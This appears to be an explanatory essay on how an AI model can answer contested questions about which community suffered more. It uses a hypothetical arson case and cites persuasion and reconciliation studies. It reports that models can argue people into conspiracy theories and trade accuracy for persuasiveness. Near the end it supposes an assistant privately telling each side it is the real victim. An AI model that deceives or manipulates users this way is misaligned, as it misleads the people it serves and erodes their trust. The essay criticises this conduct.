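This answer is right about which community lost more, but it blames 100,000 people for fires that courts have linked to nine people, and it claims there was a campaign, which nobody has established. It also belittles what happened on the Hill by calling it "a few incidents". This is implicatory denial, in which people admit the harm but treat it as unimportant. Twali, Nadler and colleagues (2020), in *Experiencing Acknowledgment Versus Denial of the Ingroup’s Collective Victimization*, include it among the subtler alternatives to literal denial, which means claiming that a group's suffering never happened.

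A calibrated answer might read:

> Over the past year, the Valley has suffered far more arson aimed at its people than the Hill has. Arsonists burned about 300 homes in the Valley and about 20 on the Hill. I'm very confident about that gap because the communities are similar in size and two separate counts agree. The Hill is right that its people were targeted too, since an inquiry found that arsonists picked 15 of the 20 homes because of who lived there. Whether either community is "persecuted" depends on the definition. Both fit the everyday meaning, but an international court would also ask whether the fires were part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians, and none has ruled on that. I'd change my answer if the counts missed hundreds of fires on the Hill, and records from earlier years could show a different pattern.

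### Stating the finding and the figures

The opening sentence answers the user's question, so she can't miss the answer among the qualifications. It also limits the claim to the one kind of harm and the one year that the evidence covers.

The assistant states how confident it is, and why, in the same sentence as the figures. "Very confident" is fair here. With a sample of 60, the true share of Valley fires that were targeted could plausibly be anywhere from 63% to 84%, but even 63% means about 190 targeted fires. The Hill had no more than 24 fires of any kind on either count.

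Blunt figures are unlikely to strengthen a Hill resident's belief in the claim they contradict. Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported this kind of backfire effect in 2010, when conservatives who read that Iraq had not had weapons of mass destruction became more likely to believe that it had. But later researchers have mostly failed to find the effect. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter (2019) tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,100 people, and none backfired. A more common problem is that corrections change beliefs too little. The meta-analyses that *Just the Facts* cites found reliable but modest effects, which often shrank or vanished among committed believers.

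Answers that address a person's own reasons seem to do better. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked people who believed a conspiracy theory to explain why, then had them discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo. A control group talked to the model about something unrelated. Discussing the theory reduced belief by about 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims true, 0.8% misleading and none false.

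That study later needed correcting. Phelan, in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, explains that the researchers applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error put stray rows into the public dataset. In the corrected data Costello, Pennycook and Rand released in September 2026, the main analyses cover 2,044 believers and the reduction is still about 20%. Nyhan, who had reported the backfire effect, has reproduced the result with his students in two independent experiments, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.

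The experiments in *Just the Facts* suggest that a short answer can work too. A single message written for the individual had about 79% of the effect of a full conversation. Halving the length of the model's replies made no detectable difference, nor did telling people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, but these two comparisons could have detected only a loss of more than about half the effect. Belief also fell among people whose friends and family largely shared it, by about 7 points more than in the control group, which is encouraging for conversations with someone whose whole village believes the same thing.

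Most of these participants believed a theory that the evidence contradicts, whereas the Hill resident's belief is partly true. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, comes closest to the subject of group conflict, and it found the effect with beliefs that have fed hatred of Jews for centuries. But giving up a false accusation against another group is probably easier than accepting that the other group has suffered more than one's own.

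### Why the answer doesn't try to persuade

Developers who respond to these results by making answers as convincing as possible risk making them less accurate. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models instructed to persuade them. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points. But when the researchers checked 466,769 of the claims, they found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

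A model pushed to produce more evidence may run out of good evidence, so a calibrated answer gives a few figures, along with how well supported they are. An answer with 25 statistics might convince more people, but some of the statistics would probably be wrong.

Models can also argue effectively for falsehoods. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. The models could raise belief substantially as well as lower it. People whose model argued for the theory rated the model as more informative and came away trusting AI more than those whose model argued against it, so a user's satisfaction isn't evidence that an answer about the fires was right. Instructing the model to give only accurate information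 made it much worse at promoting the theories, which suggests that developers should ask for accuracy and leave persuasion out of the instructions.

### Should an assistant used by millions give verdicts?

These results strengthen the case against giving verdicts at all. A popular assistant that gets the Valley wrong could mislead most of the people who ask, all in the same direction, while a newspaper would mislead only its own readers. On this view, an assistant should present the evidence and leave the conclusion to the user.

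The number of users has little bearing on how sure the assistant must be before giving a verdict. Under the rule for deciding when to publish, the required certainty depends on the harm of a wrong verdict relative to the good of a right one. If a million people read the answer instead of one, both the harm and the good become a million times larger, so the required certainty stays the same.

Scale raises the threshold only if harm grows faster than benefit. That could happen, because when everyone hears the same mistake, fewer people are left to notice it. If this tripled the harm of an error relative to the good of a correct answer, a threshold of 80% would rise to about 92%. The evidence about last year's fires would still meet that threshold.

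Leaving out the conclusion wouldn't achieve much either, since anyone who reads "300 and 20" will draw it. Leaving out the figures as well would give a million people the false impression that the losses were similar. The objection is much stronger for questions of value, such as how to weigh a lost language against lost lives, because the assistant would be pushing millions of people towards its own preference.

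### Acknowledging what is true in the weaker claim

The sentence about the Hill belongs in the answer because it is true and because a reader could easily infer the opposite from the totals. There is also some evidence that acknowledging a group's suffering makes its members more conciliatory.

Shnabel, Halabi and Noor (2013), in *Overcoming competitive victimhood and facilitating forgiveness*, gave 60 Israeli Jews and 60 Palestinians one of three short texts: one about aircraft, one about a shared Middle Eastern culture, and one presenting both peoples as victims who had lost lives, property, trust and hope. Those who read that both were victims were more willing to forgive, and less insistent that their own side had suffered more, than those who read about aircraft. A second experiment with 177 people had similar results. The text about shared culture did not reliably increase forgiveness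 in the first experiment, so a general appeal to common ground may be less useful than recognising what people have lost.

In December 2023, two months into the war in Gaza, Reinhardt and Whitehouse measured the attitudes of 159 Jewish and Muslim Americans before and after a three-minute speech by a Northern Irish politician (*Appeals to shared suffering in the context of the Israeli-Palestinian conflict*, 2025). Participants' attitudes to the other side improved slightly, and their attitudes to their own side didn't reliably change. The study had no control group, so some participants may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

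In *Winning the victim status can open conflicting groups to reconciliation*, Simantov-Nachlieli, Shnabel and Halabi (2015) told Jewish and Palestinian students that an impartial scientific analysis had found their own side to be the real victim. These students were more willing to forgive and less pessimistic about the conflict than a control group.

The largest of these experiments had a weaker result. Andrighetto, Halabi and colleagues studied 975 Bosniaks, Serbs, Israeli Jews and Palestinians in *Institutional acknowledgement of the chosen trauma in the background of its denial* (2024). Participants read an invented message from a prominent member of a rival group. The message either acknowledged the worst atrocity in the history of the participants' own people or discussed eating habits. The acknowledgement raised trust in the rival group's representatives from 2.16 to 2.73 on a seven-point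 scale, but had no reliable effect on willingness to reconcile.

| Experiment | People | Outcome | Without acknowledgement | With acknowledgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shnabel and colleagues, first | 120 | Forgiveness (1–7) | 2.65 | 3.36 |
| Shnabel and colleagues, second | 177 | Forgiveness (1–7) | 3.54 | 4.21 |
| Reinhardt and Whitehouse | 159 | Attitude to the other side (0–1) | 0.24 | 0.28 |
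| Simantov-Nachlieli and colleagues | 101 | Forgiveness and reconciliation (1–7) | 4.13 | 4.95 |
| Andrighetto and colleagues | 975 | Willingness to reconcile (1–7) | 5.0 | 5.1 |

It also matters who does the acknowledging. In three field experiments, Hameiri and Nadler (2017), in *Looking Backward to Move Forward*, found that Israeli Jews became more willing to make concessions on issues such as Jerusalem and borders when they learned that Palestinians largely acknowledged the Holocaust. Palestinians responded the same way to Israeli acknowledgement of the Nakba, the flight and expulsion of some 700,000 Palestinians in 1948. An assistant can't offer that kind of acknowledgement, because it doesn't speak for the Valley. If Valley leaders have condemned the Hill fires, it can report that, but it shouldn't invent goodwill to calm someone down.

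These researchers measured conciliation, not accuracy, and the two can conflict. Shnabel and colleagues counted it as progress when people agreed less with statements such as "my side suffered more casualties". Simantov-Nachlieli and colleagues point out that this statement is true for Palestinians. An assistant that used the line "both are victims" and left out the figures might make people more forgiving by making them less informed. The calibrated answer includes both the acknowledgement and the figures.

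### Is it disrespectful to compare suffering?

Many people would say that the answer shouldn't compare the communities at all, because a Hill family that has lost everything gains nothing from hearing how many Valley families have too. In a pilot study by Simantov-Nachlieli and colleagues, 134 Jews and Palestinians read either that their own side had suffered more or that the other side had. Those who read that the other side had suffered more were less willing to reconcile, scoring 3.36 on average against 3.71. There was no control group, so reading that the other side had suffered more may have made people less willing, reading that their own side had may have made them more willing, or both. The result is still a reason not to offer a comparison to somebody who hasn't asked for one.

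When somebody asks, refusing to answer can also be disrespectful. Valley families could reasonably resent an answer that treated 280 additional burned homes as too delicate to mention, and an official deciding where to send fire patrols needs to know about them. The calibrated answer compares how often arsonists struck, without implying that a burned house on the Hill matters less than one in the Valley.

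### The label and the conditions for changing the answer

The answer describes the events before it mentions "persecution," so a disagreement about the word doesn't turn into one about whether the fires happened. A Hill resident and a Valley resident who define the word differently can both accept the sentence.

The final sentence specifies what would change the conclusion. From "hundreds of missed fires on the Hill", the reader knows what to look for and how wrong the records would have to be. She couldn't do anything with "new information may emerge", which would be true of almost any answer. Evidence that the fire service ignored a few Hill fires would reveal a real fault but would not reverse the result.

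### When the evidence is equal

Suppose instead that the fire service counted 160 burned homes in the Valley and 150 on the Hill, while insurers counted 152 and 158. The answer would then begin:

> Neither community has clearly suffered more from arson. Each lost about 155 homes last year, and the two counts differ on which lost slightly more.

The conclusion is close to what the falsely balanced answer implied, but here the figures support it, and a reader can see that different figures would have led to a different conclusion. Naming the Valley because the fire service's total is higher would be tilt, since chance alone could easily produce a gap of ten fires. An assistant trained to avoid false balance might make this mistake.

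### When the evidence is missing

Now suppose the fire service has collapsed and the government keeps investigators out. The Valley's main organisation lists 300 burned homes in the Valley and 20 on the Hill. The Hill's organisation lists 40 in the Valley and 60 on the Hill.

> I can't tell which community has lost more. The only counts come from the two sides' own organisations, and they contradict each other. Both sides accept that arsonists burned at least 40 homes in the Valley and 20 on the Hill, but the true totals could be much higher. Satellite images or a visit by outside investigators could settle it.

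The minimum figures come from the losses each organisation concedes the other community suffered, which it has little reason to exaggerate. Saying "I can't tell" leaves open the possibility that the losses were very unequal, whereas "both sides have suffered" suggests they weren't.

The assistant can still challenge a claim that goes beyond this evidence. *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* (Uko, 2026) reports that researchers have found chatbots can reduce belief in emerging conspiracy theories. If a rumour spreads that the Hill's mayor ordered the fires, the assistant can say that nobody has produced evidence for it, without claiming to know who ordered them.

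### When the person asking is in distress

Return to the original evidence, with 300 fires in the Valley and 20 on the Hill. A Hill woman writes that someone burned her house down, that all anyone talks about is the Valley, and asks whether her people aren't the ones being persecuted. The assistant might reply:

> I'm so sorry about your home. If someone burned it because you're from the Hill, that is what most people mean by persecution, and nothing that happened in the Valley makes it less wrong. An inquiry found that arsonists picked 15 of the Hill's 20 burned homes because of who lived there. About 300 homes burned in the Valley, so I can't tell you that the Hill has suffered most, but that's no reason for you to get less help. Do you have somewhere safe to stay tonight?

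This answer gives the same facts as the calibrated one, but in a different order and with different emphasis. It leaves out the legal definition because she didn't ask about it, and keeps the "if" because the assistant doesn't know whether her home was one of the 15. If she had asked only for help finding shelter, the assistant would have had no reason to mention the Valley.

The line about help responds to the fear that acknowledging the other side's suffering will cost one's own side outside support. *A Whole Other Story* (Adelman, Leidner and colleagues, 2016) found that accounts of both sides' suffering reduced competitive victimhood and, through it, support for aggressive policies, but only among people who had less of this fear. The Hill resident may also feel accused, since some people will blame the Hill for the Valley's fires. *From the lab to the field and back* describes a model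 in which groups that others see as victims need respect and a sense of control, while groups that others see as perpetrators need moral acceptance. She could easily need both, so the answer blames arsonists rather than communities.

The assistant would be deceiving the Hill woman if it told her that the Hill is the real victim. Doing so could comfort her more, and the experiment by Simantov-Nachlieli and colleagues suggests it might even make her more forgiving. The researchers point out that one mediator can't say this to both sides at once, and suggest using two, each reassuring one party. An assistant that talks to each user privately could do the same without anyone noticing, but she would have good reason to stop trusting it once a Valley acquaintance showed her what it had told him.
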